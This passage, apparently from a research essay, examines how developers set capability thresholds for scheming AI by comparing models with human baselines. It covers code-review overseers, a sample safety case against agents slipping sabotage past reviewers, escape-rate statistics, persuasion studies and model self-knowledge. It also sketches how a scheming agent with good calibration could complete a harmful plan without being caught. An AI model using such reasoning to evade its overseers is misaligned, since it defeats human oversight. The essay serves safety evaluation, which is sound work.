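Expert judgement doesn't remove the need for a requirement either. Barrett and colleagues checked the sources that Google had cited as evidence of an expert consensus on how much situational awareness severe harm requires. They found support only for the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. An expert who considers a model far from dangerous must be comparing it with something, presumably an idea of what its overseers would miss. If so, the developer should write that idea down so that others can check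 it.

Trends and expert opinion are therefore more useful for judging how close a model is to a threshold than for deciding where to set it. The first use is compatible with a requirement anchor, and it is roughly how Google uses them.

### The difficulty of estimating a requirement

Defenders of human anchors can reply that a requirement is useless if nobody can estimate it, and that human cases are the only large body of evidence about how overseers perform against people trying to deceive them. The literature on safety cases supports the first point. When Anthropic sketched possible safety cases, it said that they should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it declined to set a target, partly because the right one depended on information it did not yet have.

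A requirement stated only in words can be hard to test. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises the definition of the stealth level as "notably vague" because it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. A developer could at least measure a model against a human percentile, even if the measurement turned out to be wrong.

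The RobotCorp case has the same difficulty. It raises the concern that an AI system might use strategies that no human uses, so that a comparison with people would understate the risk. But it acknowledges that it has no alternative threshold for an argument based on the system's inability. One proposed control searches for attacks that the agent has spread across several changes. The case describes this control as having no known standard precedent, so RobotCorp would have to work out from first principles how well it should perform.

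Testing alone can't show that a very low limit on risk has been met. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 40,000 attacks get through, a team would have to make about 120,000 independent attempts with no successes. In practice a developer would measure escapes at some higher rate and extrapolate, assuming the curve keeps its shape where there is no data. Human records can't be used to measure such low rates either. But the fraud records, though incomplete, come from real overseers who had other work to do, and few laboratory tests reproduce those conditions.

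A requirement anchor also doesn't transfer well between deployments. The RobotCorp case points out that a customer who buys a model doesn't get the developer's overseers with it. The same model may be below the threshold at Google and above it at a small firm where nobody reads the code. The case recommends that developers state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as makers of parts for other safety-critical systems do, and publish test results that customers can use in describing their own adversary. A human percentile ignores real differences between customers, though it seems more convenient because it is the same everywhere.

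### Using human data to estimate the requirement

The reply shows that developers need human evidence, but not that a human score should be the pass mark. In a combined approach, the developer first decides which harm it wants to prevent and how much risk of that harm it will tolerate. It then asks skilled people to try to get harmful actions past the overseers it will actually use, and estimates the overseers' strength from the results. It sets the threshold based on that strength and the tolerable risk.

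Suppose, in the simple model, that people of median skill succeed in 24 of 200 attempts. That 12% rate implies an overseer of about o = 2 and a threshold at the 17th percentile if the developer tolerates a 5% chance of escape. But the 95% confidence interval for the escape rate runs from about 8% to 17%, so the threshold could lie anywhere from the 9th percentile to the 30th. A cautious developer would use the 9th percentile until it had more data. The results apply only to the overseers in the trial, so the developer would need a new trial if it changed its reviewers.

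A trial like this still tests overseers only against tricks that people attempt, at the speed people work. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can act faster than people, produce more work than anyone can realistically review, and fail in the same way across many copies. Reviewers also tire of alerts and tend to trust automated output too readily. An overseer who performs at o = 2 with ten changes to check might perform at o = 0 with two hundred. So the developer should run the trial with the volume of work the AI system will generate, and then have the system make some of the attempts.

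For a requirement-anchored threshold, how well people detect concealment matters at least as much as how well they conceal things. RobotCorp plans to test detection by showing the agent's explanation of each change to one group of reviewers but not to another. The company would count the faults each group catches and check whether the rate drops as reviewers get through more changes. It also describes the adversary by comparison with one of the people who will check its work, as an agent at least as good at coding as the best reviewer.

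The combined approach is the best option, mainly because a mistake in the human data can be corrected without redefining what counts as dangerous. It requires more upkeep than a fixed percentile. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers are improving many of the abilities that scheming relies on, such as planning and predicting what other people think, because customers want them. RobotCorp responds by limiting its safety claim to three months. If anyone changes the model version, the software around it or its permissions in that time, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again.

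## Which people should supply the baseline

The combined approach depends on knowing the skill of the people who test the overseers. If these people are less skilled than the developer believes, the overseers will catch more of them and seem stronger than they are. In the earlier example, the developer assumed its recruits had median skill and inferred that the overseer was at about o = 2. If the recruits were one point below the median, the overseer is only at about o = 1. An agent at the resulting threshold would then escape about one time in eight, although the developer meant to allow one in twenty.

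With a human-anchored threshold, the same mistake has the opposite effect. Weak recruits lower the human score and therefore the threshold, so the developer restricts systems sooner than it needs to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that a poor human test can overstate a model's risk in this way. A developer that uses human results to estimate its overseers' strength must worry instead about understating the risk.

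The developer's own overseers do the checking in such a trial, but somebody else has to stand in for the schemer.

### Five groups on the same task

Persuasion is related to concealment, though someone can persuade without hiding anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well several kinds of people persuade under similar conditions. People and AI models argued for British policy positions in typed conversations with members of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The score is how much more their agreement shifted than that of a control group, who chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

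| Persuaders | Shift over control, in points (95% interval) | Hourly pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | £12 | None |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | £140 | Saw the topics 7 days ahead |
| Online workers chosen by tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice |
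| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | £30 | About 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in total |

The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two studies and also beat the canvassers in the third, so the choice of human group didn't change the result. It would matter for a weaker model. A model that shifted opinion by 6 points would beat the random online workers and lose to every other group, while one that shifted it by 9 points would beat every group except the coached debaters. A developer that promised extra precautions at "human-level persuasion" could defend saying that either model had reached that level or that it hadn't.

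The tournament began with 1,154 online workers, and after four rounds 87 of the best took part in the main study. They scored 2.5 points more than the random workers, but they also had practice, better pay and a bonus that rose with their results, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from selection.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and were the best paid, yet they did no better than the tournament winners. They had no paid research time, and they may not have gained their experience in typed chat. In another study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave canvassers a fairer test, on a task close to their trade. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6, an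 Anthropic model, raised it by 21.3 pence.

### What each population can show

A sample of the general public supports a claim about ordinary people, for example that a model is more persuasive than a typical adult. Such a claim is easy to understand, but the general public makes a poor threshold for scheming because employers don't give randomly chosen people access to their code or payroll. Most adults would fail a test that takes place in a software company because they can't program, whether or not they can hide things. A sample recruited online also consists of people who sign up for paid studies, even if it matches the population by age and sex.

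Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, are the cheapest people to test in large numbers. Their scores describe what such workers do for a given wage. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) uses crowdworkers to compare human and model decisions in 1,200 workplace scenarios. Each scenario sets a company rule against a business goal, and the participant may follow the rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a bonus for the employee or private encouragement from an executive.

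Seven workers judged each scenario. The researchers required work experience, excluded students and full-time homemakers, and discarded answers from anyone who failed an attention check. Without added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. When breaking it would benefit them personally, they broke it 20.1% of the time, compared with between 0.6% and 4.0% for three of the models tested (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss).

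These figures describe what people say they would choose, so they can't serve as the baseline for an ability threshold. A model that breaks rules less often than people may be just as capable of breaking them unnoticed. The workers also disagreed a great deal, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kawarada and colleagues therefore treat no answer as correct and compare the spread of human choices with the model's. Seven answers per scenario are enough for that comparison when averaged over hundreds of scenarios, but too few to judge a single scenario. If three of the seven workers break the rule, the true share who would break it could be from about 10% to 82%.

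Domain professionals are the natural choice for the argument from human employees. If engineers try to slip a flawed change past code review, their results could support a claim that the system does this no better than they do. But most engineers, though they know the code and the reviewers, have never tried this and are probably beginners at sabotage, so their average is likely to understate what a practised insider could do. Kawarada and colleagues also caution that specialists facing real consequences may choose differently from people answering hypothetical questions.

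AI researchers should supply the baseline for claims about automating AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 of them for *TasteVal*, which tests how well people and models plan machine-learning experiments. The recruits had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In each of the eight tasks, the person or model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for all participants, writes and runs the code.

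AI researchers resemble the insiders a laboratory would worry about most, so they suit a trial of code sabotage. But they are expensive, which keeps samples small, and a laboratory that tests its own staff is using people with a stake in the result. AI researchers also have an unfair advantage on questions about how language models work, because they can answer from professional knowledge of another kind of system rather than from self-knowledge.

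People selected for strategic skill come closest to "top human-level" performance. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. But debating rewards argument, and debaters don't need to hide which side they are on. Negotiators seem a better match for concealment, since they routinely hide how much they would concede while the other side tries to find out. Hackenburg and colleagues list them, along with salespeople and politicians, among the groups that might have done better than the people they tested. Players of bluffing games also seem a better match than debaters, though they may know nothing about software.

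Deception is the skill that matters most here, and people differ in how well they do it. But there is no championship to identify the best, and someone who has deceived an employer for years has every reason not to volunteer. The most practical substitute is probably a tournament among professionals. A developer would invite many engineers who know its systems, let them try to get flawed changes past its reviewers, and keep the most successful for the main trial. Those selected would have both the relevant knowledge and demonstrated skill at deception.

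### The average, the 90th percentile and the best

After choosing a population, a developer has to decide which score to use as the baseline. The average describes a typical member, and the 90th percentile is the score that nine in ten members fall below. Testing more people gives a steadier estimate of both. The best score, however, tends to rise as more people are tested, because each extra person is another chance of finding someone exceptional.

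Suppose researchers draw n people at random from a large population. Each has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th percentile, so the chance that all of them are is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the best of them is above the 90th percentile is therefore

1 − 0.9^n

The chance that a random sample includes at least one person from the top 10% of the population is 65% with ten people and first reaches 95% with 29. On average, the best of n randomly chosen people outperforms a fraction n/(n + 1) of the population.

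| People tested | Chance that the best is above the 90th percentile | Chance that the best is above the 99th | Average percentile of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 75th |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 91st |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 97th |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99th |

A developer that tests 29 people can be fairly sure of including someone from the top tenth, but can't find where the top tenth begins, since the best of the 29 will usually score well above that point. Even with 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 90th percentile runs from the 17th-highest score to the 5th-highest. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of including someone from the top hundredth, which is nearer to what "top human-level" suggests, needs 299 people.

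The calculation assumes random recruitment, which is optimistic for deception. Suppose people in the top tenth are half as likely to volunteer as everyone else. They then make up about 5% of volunteers, so the chance that a group of 29 includes at least one of them falls to 79%, and the developer needs 56 volunteers to bring it back to 95%.

Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt at each task as their expert baseline. The eight tasks had 24 attempts in total, an average of three each, and at least two people tried each task. If those people were a random draw from similar researchers, the best of three would be at about the 75th percentile on average, and above the 90th on roughly two of the eight tasks. So the baseline represents a good expert more than an outstanding one. It is also a composite, since different people made the best attempt on different tasks.

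The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the human baseline to reach the same results (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favours the humans, because the model's figure averages several runs while the human figure uses only the best attempt. The model's lead is good evidence that it does at least as well as ordinary experts on these tasks, but weaker evidence about how it compares with the best researchers.

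Luck also raises a best-of-group score. If 20 people all have a true ability of 50 on some test, and luck moves each result up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. A developer who used that score as the baseline would overstate the group's ability by about 9 points.

To reduce the effect of luck, Hackenburg and colleagues chose their tournament winners on one set of conversations and scored them on new ones. They also adjusted each person's result towards their group's average, since an extreme result is more likely to include good luck. After this adjustment, the best individual was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 below the AI models. Without it, 3 of the 318 individual results were far enough above the AI average to pass a common significance test. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have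 produced about 16 such results.

Some human baselines are scores for a group's combined answers. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores behind several well-known language tests. On most parts of SuperGLUE, one of those tests, the human score came from a majority vote among several workers, but on one part it was a plain average of individual scores. A majority vote can score much higher than the average voter. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would outperform each of them but not their vote.

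### Getting people's best work

Developers put a lot of effort into bringing out a model's full ability before they call it safe, and a fair comparison requires similar effort with people. Declerck and colleagues found that reported pay on the SuperGLUE tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. They suggest low pay as one reason machines were so far ahead of people on the worst-paid task. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by paying the same workers different amounts. The canvassers' results also suggest that a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high score. For concealment, a bonus for each success that the overseers miss would probably work better than a high hourly rate, because it rewards the behaviour under study.

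Practice matters when the test is unfamiliar. A monitoring program in TasteVal rejects proposals for faults such as being too vague to carry out. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human attempt, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The human rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten. Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat this as clear evidence that the test underestimated the researchers, because rejected proposals used none of their computing time. An early mistake would do more harm in a concealment trial, because the overseers would catch it and might be more suspicious afterwards.

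More practice doesn't always help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have risen at all.

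Time limits had a larger effect. The debaters wrote about 54 words in each reply and took 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether the AI was better than the best people therefore depended on whose working conditions the researchers imposed on it. For a safety threshold, the AI should work under the conditions it will have in use, because nobody will slow down a scheming agent to make the contest fair. (How long people take can also serve as a measure in its own right.)

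Equal conditions can also mean equal cost. TasteVal gave people and models the same budget of computing time and the same 120-hour limit. The average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, while the average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. For the cost of one human attempt, a developer could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result.

Jaffe and Sherburn barred their human experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Such a ban is hard to enforce on people working at home. But the people who play overseers in the trial should have any AI tools that reviewers will use at work. Otherwise, the developer will measure a form of oversight that it doesn't intend to use.

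Many people dislike deceiving others, even when a researcher has asked them to, and some will do it half-heartedly. Few other human tests have this problem. The GAIN results hint at how strong such habits are. Even when someone in authority encouraged breaking the rule, and although the stakes were imaginary, people broke it in only a third of answers. A test that combines willingness with ability will underrate people's ability to conceal things, and the model may not share their reluctance.

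The effect of reluctant participants depends on which score the developer uses. Suppose 50 people take part, 10 of them don't really try and never succeed, and the other 40 succeed 40% of the time. The average falls from 40% to 32%. The best score doesn't change unless the best deceiver was among the reluctant. The fifth-highest score marks the top tenth of all 50 people, but the top eighth of the 40 who tried. This is a good reason to prefer high percentiles to averages in tests of concealment. A developer can also ask participants afterwards how hard they tried, although people who were reluctant to deceive may be just as reluctant to admit they didn't try.

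### What a study should report

Readers can allow for these biases only if researchers describe the people they tested. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations, using a framework for how researchers should design, run and report them. McCaslin and colleagues base much of their advice on that review. They cite its criticisms that samples are often too small to give a steady estimate, and that reports claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. They also cite its warning that researchers sometimes save money by giving people a shortened test, which makes the scores less comparable. Declerck and colleagues had found an extreme case, in which people answered 3% of a test's questions while the machines answered all of them.

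To avoid these faults, researchers should work out beforehand how many people they need, recruit in ways that limit selection bias, give participants enough time and reason to try, and report the uncertainty in human scores as well as in the model's. The required numbers are often larger than expected. To have an 80% chance of telling a 12% success rate from a 20% one, a study needs about 330 independent attempts on each side.

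STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, turns such advice into a checklist for the reports developers publish with their models. They designed it for chemical and biological tests but expect it to extend easily to other dangers. Each item has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. A report that includes a human baseline must at least state how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, how much time they were allowed and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the developer recruited and motivated them, how much time they actually spent, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the model's. These details must appear in the model report even if an outside group ran the human test.

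Developers may leave out a human baseline if they explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that a human test is infeasible (because of cost, law or safety, for example) or uninformative, as when every adult would pass. To interpret the score without a human baseline, a developer might ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would worry them. A developer whose model is behind the leaders might compare it with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that when models are compared with other models, each new one can look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

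The STREAM standard covers only what developers report, so a developer could get full marks for a sample of six unmotivated students by describing it fully. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and finds noticeable gaps. Under the same rules, Google would have to add a human result to its stealth tests, or explain why it has none and what readers should use instead.

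## How well people know themselves, and how models compare

Google can't give people the test in which a Gemini model has to notice a limit on its own output, because people have no such setting. The human score may be a poor standard even on tests that people can take, because psychologists have found large gaps in people's self-knowledge.

The size of the gap depends on the question. People are very reliable about plain facts such as where they work, less reliable about how often they are right, and often wrong about why they made a choice. A scheming agent needs some of this knowledge more than the rest, so a single human score for self-knowledge would hide most of what a developer wants to learn.

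### Facts about oneself

Like the employees in the fraud records, ordinary adults differ too little in basic self-knowledge for a test to tell them apart. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had this problem when it compared 18 language models with 36 people. The full test has 14,381 questions on 15 abilities, grouped into metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The people took a 153-question version. Engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9.

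The best model's lead over the engineers is negligible, and the comparison is between the best of 18 models and the average of twelve people. The human score for self-awareness is also based on very little testing. Li and colleagues dropped two of the four self-awareness abilities from the human test because the questions don't work for people. One set of questions checks whether a model wrongly answers as if it were human, for example by claiming to need three meals a day. Another asks the model about its preferences, such as its favourite flower, ten times in separate conversations and scores how consistent it is, which wouldn't work for a person because they would remember their previous answer.

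To test a third ability, self-recognition, the model continues a short text and later tries to tell its own continuation from a human's. Three people got everything right in a pilot, so Li and colleagues fixed the human score at 100% and didn't test the other participants. But people can recognise their writing by remembering that they wrote it, which the model can't do.

That fixed score makes up half of the human result for self-awareness. Suppose a group of people and a model both score 60 on the remaining ability, and the model also scores 60 on self-recognition. The people then average 80 and the model 60, although they did equally well on the only questions both answered. Li and colleagues report that even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, and some of that lead must come from the fixed score.

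Other facts have no human equivalent. A model that knows its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, can infer that it has missed recent events. People have no cutoff because they keep learning. They also don't have to know whether they will remember the current conversation in the next one, how many copies of them are running, or whether a program is reading their chain of thought.

A researcher could ask people to answer questions as if they were an AI. Their scores would measure how much they know about AI and how well they pick up hints from the questions.

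The psychiatrist Martin Orne used a similar kind of role-play to study hypnosis. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes asking people who couldn't enter hypnosis to act as if they had. They deceived even well-trained hypnotists. Orne took their success as a sign of how much hypnotised behaviour the cues in an experiment could explain, not as a measure of hypnosis. People playing an AI could be useful in the same way. If they match a model's score, general knowledge and hints are enough to answer the questions, and that score is weak evidence that the model knows anything about itself.

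A developer is therefore better off testing directly whether the agent knows, or can find out, the plain facts a harmful plan would need.

### Judging one's own accuracy

Confidence is much easier to compare, because people and models can answer the same questions and say how sure they are. Suppose Anna answers 100 questions, says each time that she is 80% sure, and gets 65 right. She is overconfident by 15 percentage points, so she is poorly calibrated, meaning that her confidence doesn't match her accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether someone is more confident when right than when wrong. Anna shows no sensitivity, because she gave every answer the same confidence.

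Ben also gets 65 right and averages 80% confidence. But he says he is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 55 of them right, while he says he is 65% sure of the other 40 and gets only 10 right. Clara says she is 65% sure of every answer and gets 65 right.

| | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer drew more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15 points | 15 points | 50% |
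| Ben | 15 points | 17 points | 85% |
| Clara | 0 points | 0 points | 50% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, with larger groups given more weight. The last column shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, across all such pairs, with ties counted as half. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

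Clara is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which of her answers to rely on. Ben has the worst calibration error but can tell quite well. If the three were agents deciding which harmful actions to attempt, Ben would be the most dangerous. Suppose a plan needs five successes in a row and the overseers shut an agent down after one failure. Anna and Clara, who can only choose actions at random, would complete the plan about 12% of the time. Ben would attempt only actions he was 90% sure of and would complete it about 65% of the time. A threshold based on calibration would still rate Ben the least concerning of the three.

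*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about models. Two models with equal calibration error can differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper also warns that the measure in the table's last column mixes self-monitoring with skill at the task. Psychologists therefore divide the sensitivity of a person's confidence by the sensitivity expected from their task performance.

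*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same task, and that their confidence can be similarly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence comes from a 2024 study by Cash and colleagues, so the models tested are now old, but it is still the closest thing here to a fair human baseline for self-knowledge.

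The result would not hold for every subject or way of asking. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, calibration and sensitivity vary across tasks and models, and a model's stated confidence doesn't measure the same thing as the probabilities it assigns to its words. Training with human feedback also made GPT-4's probabilities less calibrated. A developer could therefore move a model above or below the human level by changing its training or how the question is asked.

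People and models have different habits when they state confidence as a number. One way around this is to show them two questions and ask which they are more confident of answering correctly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method with models and notes that psychologists use similar forced choices to reduce bias in people's responses. Anna might do well on such a test, because saying "80%" every time could be a habit of speech that hides real differences in how sure she feels.

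AwarenessBench compares people and models on the same difficult questions, but its scoring makes the results hard to interpret. It measures confidence by calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. Each person answers 15 questions, so a group can contain a single answer. If someone is rightly 70% sure of that answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points if the answer is right and 70 if it is wrong. The expected gap is therefore 42 points, even though 70% was the right confidence. Pooling many people's answers would reduce this problem.

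Li and colleagues also ask whether the respondent thinks they can answer a question, and give a point whenever that judgement is correct. A person who gets 20% of the questions right and says "no" every time scores 80, while someone who gets 60% right and judges three questions in four correctly scores 75. On expert-level questions, a respondent can therefore do well just by knowing that the questions are too hard for them.

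Accurate confidence may not require self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. The model seems to know which questions are hard in general, but little about its own particular strengths. That would be enough for many purposes, including harmful ones, but an agent would underestimate the difficulty of tasks at which it is unusually weak for a model of its kind.

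### Explaining one's own choices

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the reasons behind their judgements and choices. They drew much of their evidence from experiments that had changed what people did without changing what they said about themselves.

In one such experiment, volunteers received a series of electric shocks while learning a task. The experimenter then asked them to do it again, giving some a good reason and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed weaker physical signs of stress. The usual explanation was that they had persuaded themselves the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

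Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the studies they reviewed. They could get correlations between people's reports and behaviour for only five studies (two published, three supplied by the researchers), and all five were close to zero. In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion shifted. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

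Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves much as an observer would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. These explanations are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one. The evidence for this broad claim is uneven. Some of it rests on only five correlations, and a study that finds no significant difference in what people say may have been too small to detect one.

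Choice blindness shows the mistake in individual people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

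People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26%. Swaps were no easier to notice when the two faces looked very different, but people noticed more of them when they had unlimited time. They explained choosing faces they had actually rejected with as much confidence, detail and emotion as faces they had chosen. Some people mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, so they can't have been describing their original choice.

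Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were too polite to say so. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped shoppers' preferred jam or tea for the one they had turned down, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

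These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. But the experimenters caused the mistake by swapping the cards, which doesn't happen in ordinary life, so the results don't show that people's ordinary explanations are usually false.

Researchers can test models more strictly than people, because they can give a model preferences and so know the correct explanation for its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each character had a random weight for each of five features, such as ceiling height, so a character might well prefer low ceilings. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

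Plunkett and colleagues then used each model's new choices to work out which weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Versions of the models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01). This rules out sensible guessing, which is how Nisbett and Wilson explained people's correct reports.

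The researchers then trained the models on examples of correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For choices based on the models' own existing preferences, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could have helped the models report those preferences, which presumably resemble most people's.

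Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with a correlation of about 0.80, the highest that anyone has found for people. That figure comes from a different study, and the models had to learn their preferences from examples while playing a character. A model at 0.54 would be well below 0.80 but far above the near-zero correlations reported for people in 1977, so "human-level" means little here unless the task is specified.

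A fairer comparison would show people 50 choices by a fictional character, have them make new choices for that character, and then ask them for the weights. But people might still work out the weights deliberately from the examples, while the models had no examples in front of them when they reported the weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to use certain weights might also have trained it to describe them.

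AwarenessBench has a similar-looking test, in which the respondent solves a puzzle that includes irrelevant information and then lists the conditions they used. Li and colleagues compare the list with the conditions that were necessary, rather than with those the respondent actually used. A person who used an irrelevant condition and honestly says so loses marks, so the test measures knowledge of the puzzle at least as much as knowledge of one's own reasoning.

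It's also unclear whether explaining itself better makes a model more dangerous. A scheming model needs to predict what it will do, but it doesn't need to know why. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training models to report their reasons could help reveal dangerous motives. Li and colleagues are more wary of some related abilities, and advise developers not to train models specifically to monitor their own reasoning or keep a stable self-image. Neither study tested whether such training makes a model safer or more harmful. For setting a threshold, that question matters more than whether a model has passed the human level, because a developer first has to know whether improvement makes the model more or less dangerous.

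### Noticing a planted thought

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity and test whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activity. He told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. In control trials, he added no pattern.

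Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the concept about 20% of the time and almost never reported one that wasn't there, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Such a low rate of false alarms makes guessing unlikely. Lindsey cautions that some details the models added, such as calling a thought "overly intense", may be embellishment. If so, the models did something similar to the people who explained why they had chosen the wrong face.

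This 20% isn't directly comparable with the 13% of swapped faces that people noticed. Johansson and colleagues changed a photograph in someone's hand, while Lindsey changed the model's internal activity. Lindsey also told the models what to look for, but nobody warned the people that a face might change. Nobody knows how people would score on Lindsey's test, because there is no ready way to inject a chosen concept into a person's mind.

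A follow-up suggests that models can do better than the 20%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) used a lightweight form of extra training to raise detection as high as 95.5%, with no false alarms, on concepts that hadn't appeared in the training. The models could name the concept 71.2% of the time. Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in open-source models and examined whether a model in its altered state only notices that the text of the conversation seems odd. If so, the model would be inferring from outside evidence that something was wrong, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Either way, a developer that tested a model only before this kind of extra training could place it far below a threshold that it could soon pass.

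### What a self-rating questionnaire measures

Li and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Respondents rate how often each of 18 statements applies to them, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "almost always". One statement is about recognising and accepting one's limitations. Li and colleagues treat high ratings as evidence of good metacognition, reasoning that people or models with little metacognition usually can't report on their inner states.

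Self-ratings of insight can't be checked against an answer key, so people who overrate their insight will score better than people who know its limits, and a model that answered 5 every time would presumably get full marks. Psychologists can at least compare a person's ratings with how that person behaves or what that person's friends say. A model's rating might come from the same kind of insight, but it could also come from imitating the answers people usually give or from a modest tone that its developer trained into it, and the rating alone isn't enough to tell which.

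Across the 18 models, self-ratings on the questionnaire correlated negatively with most of the other abilities in AwarenessBench. More capable models may be more modest, or the questionnaire may measure something unrelated to ability. Either way, a high self-rating isn't a sign of a capable model, yet the questionnaire makes up a third of the metacognition score and a twelfth of the total.

A developer could make the questionnaire more useful by checking the answers against performance. A model that rates itself as almost always recognising its limitations should also be good at identifying which questions it can't answer. Without such a check, comparing people's ratings with models' ratings shows only how their self-descriptions differ.

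### Recognising a test

Volunteers in a psychology experiment know they are in an experiment but have to guess its purpose. Orne argued that most volunteers want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed, so they look for clues to the hypothesis and act accordingly. These clues, which he called demand characteristics, include rumours about the study, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself.

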